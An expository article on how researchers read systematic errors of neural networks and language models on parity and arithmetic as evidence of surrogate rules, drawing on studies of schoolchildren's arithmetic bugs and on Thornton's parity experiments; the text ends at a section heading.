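# Systematic errors of neural networks on parity and simple arithmetic

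## The tasks and the networks

Neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Networks trained or prompted to compute parity, sums and products often make mistakes, and many of these mistakes follow a pattern. A network may fail on only one kind of input, or it may repeatedly give the same sort of wrong answer. Researchers study these patterns for clues to what a network computes instead of the correct function.

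Earlier research on schoolchildren interpreted mistakes in the same way. A group that included Brown and Van Lehn used diagnostic programs to analyze thousands of pupils' subtraction exercises, and built a catalogue of "bugs", errors regular enough to define precisely. For example, a pupil with one such bug subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, regardless of which number each digit belongs to, and so answers 25 for 52 − 37. This pupil will get every problem that requires borrowing wrong and all others right, so a teacher who has found the bug can predict the next wrong answer.

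### Four tasks with exact answers

The parity of a string of bits (zeros and ones) depends on whether the string contains an odd or an even number of ones. By the usual convention the answer is 1 for odd and 0 for even. Three bits allow eight strings:

| String | Count of ones | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 110 | 2 | 0 |
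| 111 | 3 | 1 |

Parity depends only on the number of ones, not on the order of the bits. Changing any one bit flips the parity, so someone who sees only two of the three bits can do no better than guess. With two bits, parity is the same function as "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1.

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock, because 5 + 9 = 14 and 14 divided by 12 leaves remainder 2. Parity is a similar task. Fahlman's *Parity*, which describes the task as a benchmark for networks, defines it as the sum of the bits modulo 2.

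Long addition, the method most people learn at school, adds numbers one column at a time from right to left. In 276 + 527, the right column is 6 + 7 = 13, which gives the digit 3 and a carry of 1. The middle column is 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and another carry of 1. The left column is 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 803. The total in each column, including any carry from the right, is the column sum. A column sum of 9 or 10, like the one in the middle column here, is a close carry, because an error of one unit can change whether a 1 moves to the left.

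Multiplication combines many small products with additions and carries. For example, 34 × 29 is the sum of 34 × 9 = 306 and 34 × 20 = 680, which is 986. Some digits of a product are harder to compute than others. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors (4 × 9 = 36, so 986 ends in 6), while a digit in the middle depends on several pairs of digits.

These tasks are useful largely because they are so simple compared with what networks now do. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, point out that with simple synthetic tasks, experimenters control the training data exactly, already have algorithms that solve the problem, and can check every output. Often they can also test every input. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, and Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested seven sizes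 of the language model Qwen2.5 on all 9,801 products of two numbers from 1 to 99. When there are too many inputs to list, a program can sample as many as the experiment needs. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, sampled odd numbers below a trillion as inputs to a rule that turns one odd number into another. There are 500 billion possible inputs, so their test examples almost never coincided with their training examples.

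Every input also falls into exact classes, such as strings with two ones, sums with three carries, or integers that leave remainder 1 on division by 8. Assigning inputs to these classes requires no judgment, unlike deciding whether a photograph is blurred or an essay is vague. Experimenters can therefore compare error rates between unambiguous classes.

### Networks and training

A feedforward network passes numbers in one direction, from inputs through one or more layers of hidden units to an output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds them up and applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as giving 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Three hidden units are enough to compute three-bit parity. Each adds up the bits, and the three switch on when the count of ones reaches 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Their weights into the output are +1, −1 and +1, so for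 counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 the output is 0, 1, 0 and 1, as in the table above.

In practice, a network's weights are set by training rather than by hand. Training by gradient descent starts from random weights. The program feeds in an example (or a small batch) and uses a formula called the loss to measure how far the output is from the correct answer. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, moves every weight slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next example. This procedure can take a long time to find suitable weights, even when they exist. Fahlman records the results of Tesauro and Janssens, who in 1988 trained small networks on parity and updated the weights after each example. Two-bit parity took about 95 presentations of an example on average, and eight-bit parity took about 500,000. Runs that got stuck have little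 effect on these averages.

Those networks were trained on every possible string until all their answers were correct, which a network can achieve by memorizing the answers one by one. To find out whether a network has learned something more general, experimenters test it on inputs held back from training. Meng and colleagues, for example, generate 500,000 examples per task, train on 98% of them, and split the rest equally between validation (checks during development) and the final test. Most of the evidence from small networks concerns residual errors, the mistakes that persist on held-out inputs once training has ended or accuracy has levelled off. These errors can depend on when experimenters choose to stop training. On modular addition, a network can fit its training examples perfectly and begin to answer held-out ones correctly only much later, an effect called grokking.

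The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a network for processing sequences. It reads text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, or one or more digits, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on information from other positions, and a small feedforward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same question normally gets the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so answers can vary. Because tokens are produced from left to right, a transformer usually has to write the leading digit of a sum first, even though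 that digit may depend on a carry that starts at the far right.

The usual score is exact-match accuracy, the share of inputs for which the whole answer is right. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested language models on sums. They remove commas from each response and look for the span of digits closest to the true sum, so "1,234" passes and "1 234" fails. A response with several numbers passes if one of them is correct. Exact match does not distinguish near misses from nonsense, so finding the causes of errors requires looking at the wrong answers themselves. For 34 × 29, one of the Qwen2.5 models in Sato's tests gave 1006. The last digit is right and the answer is off by exactly 20, as if a carry had gone wrong. Wrong answers on parity give no such clues, because only one wrong answer is possible and guessing already scores about 50%, so the evidence has to come from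 which inputs the network gets wrong.

### How a number reaches the network

The same integer can reach a network in quite different forms. The base is the number of distinct digits available: ten in ordinary notation, two in binary. A language model adds a further complication, since its tokens may hold several digits at once. Here is the integer 1234 in five encodings:

| Encoding | What the network receives | Symbols |
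|---|---|---|
| Base 2 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 | 11 |
| Base 10, one digit per token | 1 2 3 4 | 4 |
| Base 100 | 12 34 | 2 |
| Three-digit tokens, cut from the left | 123 4 | 2 |
| Three-digit tokens, cut from the right | 1 234 | 2 |

The choice of base affects which properties of a number can be read directly from its digits. The last three binary digits give the remainder on division by 8, so a number ending in 010 has remainder 2. In base 10, the last three digits also determine the remainder, but finding it requires dividing them by 8. In base 3, the remainder depends on every digit. Charton and Narayanan therefore trained one transformer for each base from 2 to 57 on the same task.

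Language models split numbers into tokens in different ways. According to Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, GPT-3 had an irregular vocabulary in which most multiples of ten had their own token but a number such as 711 might not. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every string of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers from the left. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, report that the newer Llama models also use tokens of up to three digits, while the Qwen models give each digit its own token. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) shows that the number 100 takes one token in Llama-3, three in Gemma and Qwen, and four in Mistral and Phi, which put an extra token in front.

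When a number is cut into tokens from the left, the token 123 stands for 1,230 in 1234, for 12,300 in 12345 and for 123,000 in 123456. *IGC* (2025), which examined Llama 3.1 8B, notes that the place value of a digit then depends on the length of the whole number, information that the token does not carry. Commas avoid the problem by forcing the cuts to fall at the thousands, and Singh and Strouse used them to compare the two groupings on the same sums.

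### Three settings

The evidence on arithmetic errors comes from three different kinds of experiments, and an explanation that holds for one may not hold for another.

A small network trained on a single task is the easiest to explain, because the experimenter has every training example, can repeat the training from different random weights and can inspect the network's internal numbers. Charton and Narayanan's transformers had four layers to read the input and one to write the output. After training on about 300 million examples each, they made such regular mistakes that the two researchers could explain nearly all of them. But such networks are unlike ordinary language models, which train on an enormous mixture of tasks. Meng and colleagues object that single-task studies cannot reveal how tasks affect one another.

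When a language model answers immediately, its errors are harder to explain, because outsiders rarely know which sums and products were in its training text. Bie and colleagues asked their models "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Sato asked for "only the integer" and found that the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 gave 10314 for 127 × 82 (the product is 10414) and said that 11000 has an odd number of ones (it has two). Such errors depend on the model and, to some extent, on the wording of the prompt. With Sato's basic prompt, Qwen2.5-3B made no mistakes on products of numbers up to 15, but with another prompt it was error-free only up to 12.

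Models that answer "at once" do different amounts of work in each run of the network, depending on how they split numbers into tokens. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) compares models that treat 347 as one token with models that split it into 3, 4 and 7. To answer 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens has to produce the full answer in one run, whereas a model with single-digit tokens produces one digit per run.

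A language model may instead write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each step becomes part of the text that the network reads next, so a long calculation breaks up into short ones. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, recounts how this improved answers in arithmetic and how developers then trained models to reason before answering. Users of OpenAI's reasoning models can now set the reasoning effort anywhere from none to a maximum. The same model can therefore answer with or without intermediate steps, and a request for just the answer does not by itself rule out hidden steps. Writing steps also has drawbacks. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) says that leading models depend on excessive numbers of reasoning tokens for arithmetic, and Sato notes that one wrong product in a chain can spoil everything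 after it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually calculated Bie and colleagues' sums with a short program and did much better than the other models. It still made some errors because it did not run a program or copied the result wrongly. Such errors are in tool use, so they give little information about how the network itself adds.

### Random slips and systematic errors

In the earlier example of 276 + 527, a model that fails to carry from the middle column writes 703 instead of 803. If it does this only occasionally, with some probability at each close carry, the mistake is a random slip, and one can estimate how often such sums fail but not which of them will fail next. Misalignment is more systematic, because a single wrong rule determines every digit of the answer. For example, a model that adds 555555 and 123456 as though the second number had an extra zero at the end gets 1790115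 instead of 679011.

"Random" and "systematic" can also describe a model's errors when someone asks it the same question repeatedly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use the words roughly in this sense. They divide a model's error into bias, the tendency to settle on one particular wrong answer, and variance, the tendency to give different answers on different attempts, and report the share of the error that comes from variance. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) objects that this share can mislead. A model that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine gets the maximum inconsistency score of 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125.

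A further difficulty in arithmetic is that how consistently a model repeats an error doesn't show whether its errors follow a rule. Under greedy decoding, a model that gets a product wrong gives the same wrong answer each time, so its error is all bias, even if its failures are scattered over the multiplication table without any rule. Under sampling, a model may fail on a given sum only one time in ten, yet fail almost exclusively on sums with close carries. Repeating a problem measures how stable the answer is, but finding out whether the errors follow a rule requires comparing different classes of input.

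## How errors are read as evidence of a feature

To analyze a network's errors, researchers first sort the inputs into classes, such as strings with the same number of ones or sums with the same number of carries. They choose these classes because they guess that some feature of the input affects the network's answer. The resulting table of errors can reveal only the features they sorted by, or features correlated with them.

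### From error rates to a surrogate rule

The error rate of a class, P(wrong | class), is the fraction of inputs in the class that the model gets wrong. It is easy to confuse with P(class | wrong), the fraction of all errors that fall in the class, which depends heavily on the size of the class. If 90% of the test sums involve a carry and carries don't affect the model's accuracy, about 90% of its errors will still involve a carry.

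The error rate for each class of inputs should be compared with a baseline. On parity, a network that guesses at random is wrong about half the time in every class. A network that always answers "even" is also wrong half the time overall, but its error rate is 0% on inputs with an even number of ones and 100% on inputs with an odd number. On tasks with many possible answers, a guess is almost never right, so the natural baseline for one class is the error rate in the other classes.

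Properties of the wrong answers can also be compared with a baseline. The correct answers in Charton and Narayanan's task are always odd, but their base-27 transformer gave even answers to about a quarter of the test inputs. These made up 88% of its errors. A model that picked odd or even at random would give even answers only half the time, so they had good reason to look for a cause.

A surrogate rule is a simple procedure that states a cause of the network's errors in a testable form. It takes the same inputs as the network and should give the same answers, including the wrong ones. Some of the clearest cases come from research on schoolchildren's arithmetic. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a pupil whose teacher believed for much of a school year that the pupil's mistakes were random. For 2975 + 1828, he answered 3191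 instead of 4803. Whenever a column came to 10 or more, he wrote down the carry digit and forgot the units digit. From right to left, 5 + 8 = 13 became 1, 7 + 2 gave 9, 9 + 8 = 17 became 1, and 2 + 1 gave 3.

The same habit appeared in his multiplication. He worked column by column, as in addition, and answered 24 to 68 × 46, taking the 4 from 8 × 6 = 48 and the 2 from 6 × 4 = 24. This supports the rule better than another wrong sum would, because the rule was inferred from his additions and also explains a different kind of exercise. The rule does not explain why he added 17 + 8 correctly. Brown and colleagues suggest that he did easy sums another way, possibly by counting on his fingers. That may well be true, but it was added to explain the exception and needs a separate test.

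A surrogate rule can correctly predict which problems will be answered wrongly and still not predict the wrong answers themselves. The rule "This pupil fails whenever he has to carry" would pick out most of the same sums without explaining the answer 3191. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, therefore require a bug to predict both which problems on a test a pupil will get wrong and the digits of each wrong answer. They accept a bug only if it generates the pupil's answers to the entire test. In parity, each string has only one possible wrong answer, so a rule can be tested only on which strings it predicts will be answered wrongly.

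### Two error profiles on four-bit parity

Four-bit strings are few enough to work through completely. A network made of a single threshold unit, also called a perceptron, can weight all four bits equally and have its threshold set so that it outputs "odd" when at most one bit is 1 and "even" otherwise. It classifies strings with one, two or four ones correctly, but misclassifies 0000 and the four strings with three ones.

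A larger network might learn to compute the parity of the first three bits but ignore the fourth. It would be right whenever the fourth bit is 0, because a 0 doesn't change the parity, and wrong whenever it is 1. The table compares the errors of the two networks.

| Count of ones | Strings | Wrong: threshold unit | Wrong: fourth bit ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| 1 | 4 | 0 (0%) | 1 (25%) |
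| 2 | 6 | 0 (0%) | 3 (50%) |
| 3 | 4 | 4 (100%) | 3 (75%) |
| 4 | 1 | 0 (0%) | 1 (100%) |
| All | 16 | 5 (31%) | 8 (50%) |

The network that ignores a bit is as accurate overall as a coin flip, but none of its errors are random. The choice of classes affects how those errors are interpreted. The error rate climbs steadily from 0% to 100% as the number of ones increases, so someone who saw only this column might conclude that the network has trouble with inputs that contain many ones. Sorting the same 16 answers by the value of the fourth bit gives error rates of 0% and 100%, and the apparent effect of the count disappears.

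The threshold unit's five errors are the fewest that any single unit can make on four bits. For n bits, suppose that a unit with equal weights gives one answer to strings with at most k ones and the other answer to the rest. Write C(n, j) for the number of n-bit strings with exactly j ones. Among the strings with at most k ones, the even strings outnumber the odd ones by

C(n, 0) − C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) − … ± C(n, k),

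where a negative total means that the odd strings are ahead. Each C(n, j) equals C(n−1, j) + C(n−1, j−1), so neighbouring terms cancel and only ±C(n−1, k) remains. Even and odd strings are equally numerous overall, so among the strings with more than k ones the opposite parity leads by the same margin. A unit that gives the leading answer on each side of its threshold therefore has 2 × C(n−1, k) more right answers than wrong ones. Right and wrong answers together number 2ⁿ, which leaves

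2ⁿ⁻¹ − C(n−1, k)

errors. C(n−1, k) is largest in the middle of its range, at k = ⌊(n−1)/2⌋, which is (n−1)/2 rounded down. The minimum is 8 − 3 = 5 errors for four bits and 128 − 35 = 93 errors out of 256 for eight. For 20 bits the error rate is already 41%, so a single unit does little better than guessing on long strings.

This calculation assumes equal weights, but unequal weights do not reduce the minimum number of errors. In the chain 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111, 1111, each string has one more bit switched on. If a unit's weights are all positive, its total can only rise along the chain, so its answer changes at most once. The correct answer changes at every step, so at least two of the unit's five answers are wrong. The same reasoning gives at least one error on each of the chains 0010, 0110, 1110; 0100, 0101, 1101; and 1000, 1001, 1011. The two remaining strings, 1010 and 1100, may both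 be right, so the minimum is 2 + 3 = 5. If a weight is negative, swapping 0 and 1 in that position makes it positive and reverses every correct answer, so the count still holds. *The Minimum Number of Errors in the N-Parity and its Solution* (Torres-Moreno, Aguilar and Gordon, 2002) examines this minimum for strings of N bits and also solves the task with an incremental network.

Sixteen units reach the minimum on four bits in this way, each centred on a different string. A unit gives one answer to inputs that differ from its central string in at most one position and the other answer to the rest. The unit in the table is centred on 0000. A unit centred on 0011 also makes five errors, on 0011 and on the four strings that differ from it in three positions (1000, 0100, 1101 and 1110). When the inputs are sorted by their number of ones, from zero to four, its error rates are 0, 50, 17, 50 and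 0%, which looks like a vague difficulty with strings that have an odd number of ones. When the inputs are sorted by the number of positions in which they differ from 0011, the rates are 100, 0, 0, 100 and 0%. The errors are as regular as those in the table, but the number of ones is the wrong feature to sort by.

### Writing the errors as a product of bits

A change of notation makes it possible to search for the right feature more systematically. Write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, and call the four bits x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. Every one in the string now reverses the sign of the product x₁x₂x₃x₄, so the product is +1 for even strings and −1 for odd strings. That product is the target. A network that ignores the fourth bit outputs x₁x₂x₃. Multiplying target by prediction gives

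(x₁x₂x₃x₄) × (x₁x₂x₃) = x₁² x₂² x₃² x₄ = x₄,

because the square of +1 or −1 is always 1. Target times prediction is +1 wherever the network is right and −1 wherever it is wrong. The pattern of errors is therefore an exact copy of the bit that the network ignores.

The same algebra applies to a network that ignores several bits. If it ignores both x₃ and x₄, the product is x₃x₄, so the network is wrong when exactly one of these bits is a 1 in ordinary notation. For inputs with zero to four ones, its error rates are 0, 50, 67, 50 and 0%. The overall error rate is again 50%, but the rates no longer rise steadily with the number of ones, as they did in the table.

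Real networks rarely follow such neat rules all the time, and the Walsh–Fourier expansion extends the idea to any pattern of errors. It writes the pattern r (+1 for right, −1 for wrong) as a weighted sum of products of bits:

r = Σ c(S) × (product of the bits in S).

The sum runs over every set S of bit positions, including the empty set, for which the product is defined as 1. The coefficient c(S) is the average, over all strings, of r times the product of the bits in S. A coefficient of +1 or −1 means that the errors coincide exactly with that product or its opposite, and a coefficient of 0 means that they are uncorrelated with it. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so if one coefficient is large, the others must be small. The coefficient of the empty set is the accuracy minus the error rate.

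For the network that ignores the fourth bit, c({4}) is 1 and the other 15 coefficients are 0. For the threshold unit in the table, the coefficient is 3/8 for the empty set, 1/8 for each single bit, −1/8 for each pair, −3/8 for each set of three and 3/8 for all four bits, so no single product accounts for its errors. The expansion still gives a clue to the unit's method, because multiplying by the target turns a product of three bits into the one bit left out. The four coefficients of −3/8 therefore mean that the unit's answers correlate with each bit taken separately, as one would expect if it adds up the bits and compares the total with a threshold.

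Such an expansion always fits, because it uses 16 coefficients to describe the right or wrong answers on 16 four-bit strings. Only a pattern with a few dominant coefficients supports a simple explanation, and such a pattern is harder to identify when the test data are incomplete. The expansion for ten-bit strings has 1,024 coefficients, and a researcher who tests 100 of the strings can only estimate each coefficient to within about 0.1. If the network guesses at random, the largest of the 1,024 estimates will usually exceed 0.3 by chance. An estimate of that size would be good evidence if the researcher had named the set of bits in advance, but weak evidence if she found it by searching through all the sets.

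### Classes that overlap and classes that are too small

Many features of arithmetic problems are correlated. Longer sums have more digits to get wrong and also more carries. Adding two random five-digit numbers produces about 2.4 carries on average, and adding two random ten-digit numbers produces about 4.9. A model that gets each digit of a sum wrong with a probability of 2%, whether or not the column involves a carry, would fail on about 10% of five-digit sums and 18% of ten-digit sums. In an equal mix of the two, nearly all the sums with at most one carry have five digits, and all those with six or more have ten. The error rate would therefore rise from about 10% to 18% as the number of carries increases, even though carries have no effect on this model.

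One can separate the effect of length from that of carries by comparing sums of the same length with different numbers of carries, and then sums of different lengths with the same number of carries. Matched pairs are better still, because changing one digit so that a column sum goes from 9 to 10 creates a new carry and leaves nearly everything else unchanged. On parity, one can flip a single bit of a string and check whether the network's answer flips too. If the network ignores the fourth bit, flipping that bit never changes its answer.

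Small classes cause a different problem, because high error rates in them can easily arise by chance. If a network gets 7 out of 10 strings in a class wrong, the evidence is weak, since a network guessing at random would do at least that badly 17% of the time. With 70 errors out of 100, the probability falls to about 1 in 25,000. Some classes cannot be enlarged, however. Only one string of any given length consists entirely of zeros, so a single network's error rate on it under greedy decoding is either 0% or 100%. Further evidence on that class has to come from other networks.

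Retraining a network from different random weights shows whether its errors recur. If it fails on the same classes of input in run after run, the cause probably lies in the task, the training data or the type of network. Two of Charton and Narayanan's transformers, which used different number bases, were both right or both wrong on 98% of test inputs, compared with about 70% expected for two models with the same accuracy but unrelated errors.

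Pooling training runs before examining each one can hide the evidence of a feature. Suppose that 16 runs on four-bit parity each produce a different one of the 16 best threshold units. Every string is then wrong in exactly five runs, because it is the centre of one unit and differs in three positions from the centres of four others. The pooled error rate is therefore 31% for every string, even though each network follows an exact rule.

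### Rules that fit too easily

With enough candidate features, some class will look unusual by chance. If a researcher checks 20 unrelated classes and counts a result as notable when it would occur by chance 5% of the time, she will make one false discovery on average. The risk is greater when she invents the rule after seeing the errors.

Brown and colleagues collected some evidence on how readily people do this. They tested 24 education students before and after about an hour and a half with BUGGY, a computer game in which players work out an imaginary pupil's bug. Each test contained ten sets of four wrongly solved problems. In seven sets a single rule explained all the errors, and in three the errors were random. Practice helped with the regular sets, where complete explanations rose from 55 to 75 out of 168. On the random sets, students proposed a rule 19 times and recognized the errors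 as random 9 times before the game, compared with 24 and 13 times afterwards. The changes on the random sets are too small to show that the game had an effect, but in both tests the students who attempted these sets proposed a rule about twice as often as they recognized the errors as random.

A weak rule can also survive if people treat the answers that contradict it as exceptions. Brown and colleagues warn that a teacher who believes strongly in a hypothesis may dismiss contrary answers as noise. Some of these answers are noise, and Brown and VanLehn distinguish bugs from slips, in which a pupil does something unintended. But people can defend almost any rule if they are free to call contrary answers slips, so a fair test needs a limit on exceptions set in advance.

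The language in which researchers write their rules matters too. Other researchers had reproduced many subtraction bugs by deleting or replacing steps in a model of the correct method. Brown and VanLehn point out that not every such edit produces a real bug, so the theorist has to choose the edits, and success may show little more than that the language is flexible. They require their own theory to generate all the known bugs without generating "star-bugs", procedures so absurd that experts agree no pupil would ever follow them. The equivalent for a neural network would be to check that a family of surrogate rules fits the network's errors much better than it fits random errors.

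*The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs that used collections of rules to diagnose subtraction errors could not diagnose about half of the children they analyzed. One possible reason is that pupils switch between bugs, which VanLehn called "bug migration" in a 1990 passage quoted in *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*. On his account, a pupil has a stable but incomplete procedure, gets stuck at the same point each time, and improvises different ways of carrying on. An observer could then predict where the trouble starts but not which wrong digits the pupil will write. A language model that samples its answers could behave the same way, so a surrogate rule that predicts where errors fall may be worth keeping even if it fails to predict the answers.

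### Choosing between rival rules

Several rules may explain the same errors. In one example from Brown and colleagues, a pupil, Max, subtracts 284 from 437 and gets 253 instead of 153. Max never borrows. He has the smaller-from-larger bug, so in the tens column he works out 8 − 3 = 5. His teacher imagines that he worked out 13 − 8 = 5, and concludes that he borrowed from the hundreds column but forgot to reduce the 4 to a 3.

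The two methods agree here only because 3 and 8 differ by 5. They give different answers to 437 − 264, where a pupil who forgets to reduce the 4 answers 273 and Max would answer 233. Only five of the 45 pairs of digits that require borrowing differ by 5, so the methods have a 1 in 9 chance of agreeing on a randomly chosen problem with one column that requires borrowing. With three such problems, the chance that they agree on all three is 1 in 729.

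A team of teachers who played BUGGY made a similar mistake. The program gave 13 for 17 + 5, 15 for 18 + 6 and 23 for 43 + 79. The team decided that the imaginary pupil was adding the carry digit to the units digit in any column that came to more than 9. This fits all three answers. In 17 + 5, for instance, 7 + 5 = 12 gives 1 + 2 = 3, with the 1 from 17 in front. BUGGY then tested the hypothesis on new problems, beginning with 21 + 39. The team's rule gives 51, but the program's answer was 15. The actual bug was adding all the digits regardless of column. The team had chosen practice problems very similar to the original example, so each new answer seemed to confirm a rule that larger numbers would have shown to be wrong. When they tried 51 + 1707 and got 21, they soon found the right explanation.

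Brown and colleagues recommend differential diagnosis, which means always keeping at least two hypotheses and picking problems on which they predict different answers. BUGGY's final test consisted of five new problems, and the program tried to include three that the bug would spoil and two that it would leave correct, so a rule could fail by predicting too many errors or too few. For neural networks, the equivalent is to write down the surrogate rule, freeze it, and apply it to test inputs that were not used to discover it. On four-bit parity, the researcher has already seen every string, so a new training run has to take the place of new inputs.

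Even on fresh data, some matches will be accidental, and the rate is often easy to calculate. If a network made five errors on randomly chosen four-bit strings, it would match the threshold unit in the table with probability 1 in 4,368, the number of ways to choose 5 strings from 16. If the researcher would have accepted a match with any of the 16 best units, the probability rises to 1 in 273. Allowing a rule to be adjusted likewise makes an accidental match more likely. This matters for misalignment in long addition, where the rule may shift either number by one or more places and each version could match a wrong answer by luck.

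Tests of this kind cannot separate some rival explanations. Brown and colleagues describe two bugs that produce the same answers to all addition problems. One pupil adds each column without carrying, then writes the total number of carries at the left of the answer. Another writes each carry in front of the next digit of the top number, so in 38 + 46 the 3 becomes 13. Both pupils answer 174. To tell the bugs apart, a teacher would have to watch the pupils work or ask them what they are doing.

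Two networks can make the same errors for different reasons, and intervening on their internal workings can reveal the difference. For example, two networks might both get four-bit parity wrong exactly when the fourth bit is 1. One never uses that bit, while the other computes the correct parity of all four bits and then, in a later layer, reverses its answer whenever the fourth bit is 1. If a researcher blanks the connection that carries the fourth bit into that later layer, the second network answers every string correctly, while the first network's answers don't change. The errors show that neither network's answers depend on the fourth bit, but only the intervention shows that one of them had computed the correct parity.

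## Held-out parity in small networks

A network that has learned nothing useful about the parity of unseen strings should still get about half of them right. Small networks sometimes do much worse. In *Backpropagation Can't Do Parity Generalisation*, Thornton (1996) used backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradients for gradient descent, to train networks on 15 of the 16 four-bit strings, then tested them on the remaining one.

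Thornton's networks had one hidden layer of between 3 and 80 units. For each size he collected 20 runs in which the network had fitted its training strings almost perfectly, and he picked the missing string at random. He then measured the average difference between the network's output and the correct answer, so an output of 0.5 would always give an error of 0.5. The error was negligible on the training strings but considerably worse than chance on the missing string, and no size of network generalised. He also tried C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, and it gave the wrong answer for the missing string in all 16 versions of the task.

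Labels for 15 of the 16 strings don't determine the last label, because they fit both parity and a function that differs from parity only on the missing string. A learner with no preference between the two would be right half the time. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, simulated an unbiased learner of this kind on seven-bit functions, with 64 strings for training and 64 for testing, and it did no better than chance. Real networks do have preferences. In the same paper, networks with random weights produced functions with simple, compressible output tables exponentially more often than complicated ones. So a network that is wrong more often than chance must have a preference for the wrong function.

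### How one missing string misleads a learner

Suppose the missing string is 0110, which is even. Eight of the 16 strings begin with 0, and four of those are even and four odd. Without 0110, only three even strings remain against four odd ones, so a first bit of 0 now points slightly towards "odd". The same happens with the other bits, and the effect grows when several bits are taken together:

| Bits that match the missing string | Training strings | Right label | Wrong label |
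|---|---|---|---|
| None required | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Any one bit | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Any two bits | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Any three bits | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These counts are enough to explain C4.5's failures. A decision tree sorts strings by one bit at a time and gives each group the majority label of its training strings. Wherever the sorting stops, the missing string lands in a group where the wrong label has the majority.

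Thornton explains the networks' errors in a similar way. The four strings that differ from 0110 by one bit are all odd, so a network that relies on similarity to its training strings will classify 0110 as odd.

In the ±1 notation from the previous section, parity is one of the 16 products of bits, and none of the other 15 is correlated with it over all 16 strings. Once one string is missing, each of the 15 has a correlation of +1/15 or −1/15 with the training labels, and the sign always pushes the prediction toward the wrong answer on the missing string. Suppose a learner leaves out the parity product, multiplies each of the other 15 by its correlation, and adds up the results. The total is 1/15 of the correct answer on every training string, so its sign is right, but on the missing string it is −1 times the correct answer. If the learner multiplies all its weights by 15, it fits the training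 data exactly and outputs −15 times the correct answer on the missing string.

If this account is correct, the effect should weaken on longer strings. With twelve bits and one missing string, 2,047 training strings match the missing string at any given position, and 1,024 of them, barely more than half, have the opposite parity. The nearest neighbours would still mislead the network, since all twelve have the opposite parity.

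For networks, the argument establishes only a tendency. Each of Thornton's runs produced one test answer, and the average error doesn't show whether a few runs were completely wrong or many were mildly wrong. A network could have answered correctly by counting ones. If the missing string was 0110, for example, the other five strings with two ones were all in the training data, labeled "even". Only 0000 and 1111 have a number of ones that no other string has, so a network that gave the same answer to strings with the same number of ones would have been right on 14 of the 16 possible missing strings. Thornton's networks evidently fitted their training strings in some other way.

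### Statistical neutrality

Thornton traces the difficulty to statistical neutrality. A task is statistically neutral if learning the value of any one input leaves every possible output at its chance probability. Parity meets an even stricter condition, because knowing three of the four bits still leaves "odd" and "even" equally likely. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) says this makes parity very hard for networks on uniformly random inputs, because a learner has to identify every relevant bit before any of them helps.

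Thornton shows that modular addition is also neutral as long as the number of values each input can take is a multiple of the number of possible outputs. The converse is false, although his earlier paper, *Parity: The Problem that Won't Go Away* (1995), claimed that every neutral task with suitable numbers of values is equivalent to modular addition. For example, the parity of the first two bits of a three-bit string is neutral, but changing the third bit never changes the answer, whereas in modular addition it always would.

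To show that neutrality matters beyond parity, Thornton made up a "likelihood" task with 16 short sentences. The answer is yes for "person consumes heat", no for "person consumes silicon", and yes for "computer consumes silicon". Each word has a value, and the answer is yes when the values in a sentence add up to an even number. Person, consumes and heat count as 0; computer, dislikes and electricity as 1; moisture as 2; and silicon as 3. C4.5 again failed on the held-out case all 16 times, but the networks' error stayed near chance.

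Thornton considers chance performance the natural result for a method that cannot handle neutral tasks, and attributes the worse-than-chance result on parity to deleting a case. But deletion also skews the likelihood task. Without "person consumes heat", two of the three remaining sentences about heat have the answer no.

A likely reason for the difference is that heat and moisture are interchangeable in this task. "Person consumes moisture" is still in the training data and suggests the right answer, while the other four sentences that differ from the missing one by a single word suggest the wrong one. Thornton's 1995 experiments fit this explanation. When he gave the network a separate input for each word, two hidden units were enough to get the missing sentence right reliably. With separate inputs, a network can give heat and moisture the same weights. Recoding four-bit parity in the same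 way did not help, and in parity the two values of a bit are not interchangeable.

### Networks that learn parity from some of the strings

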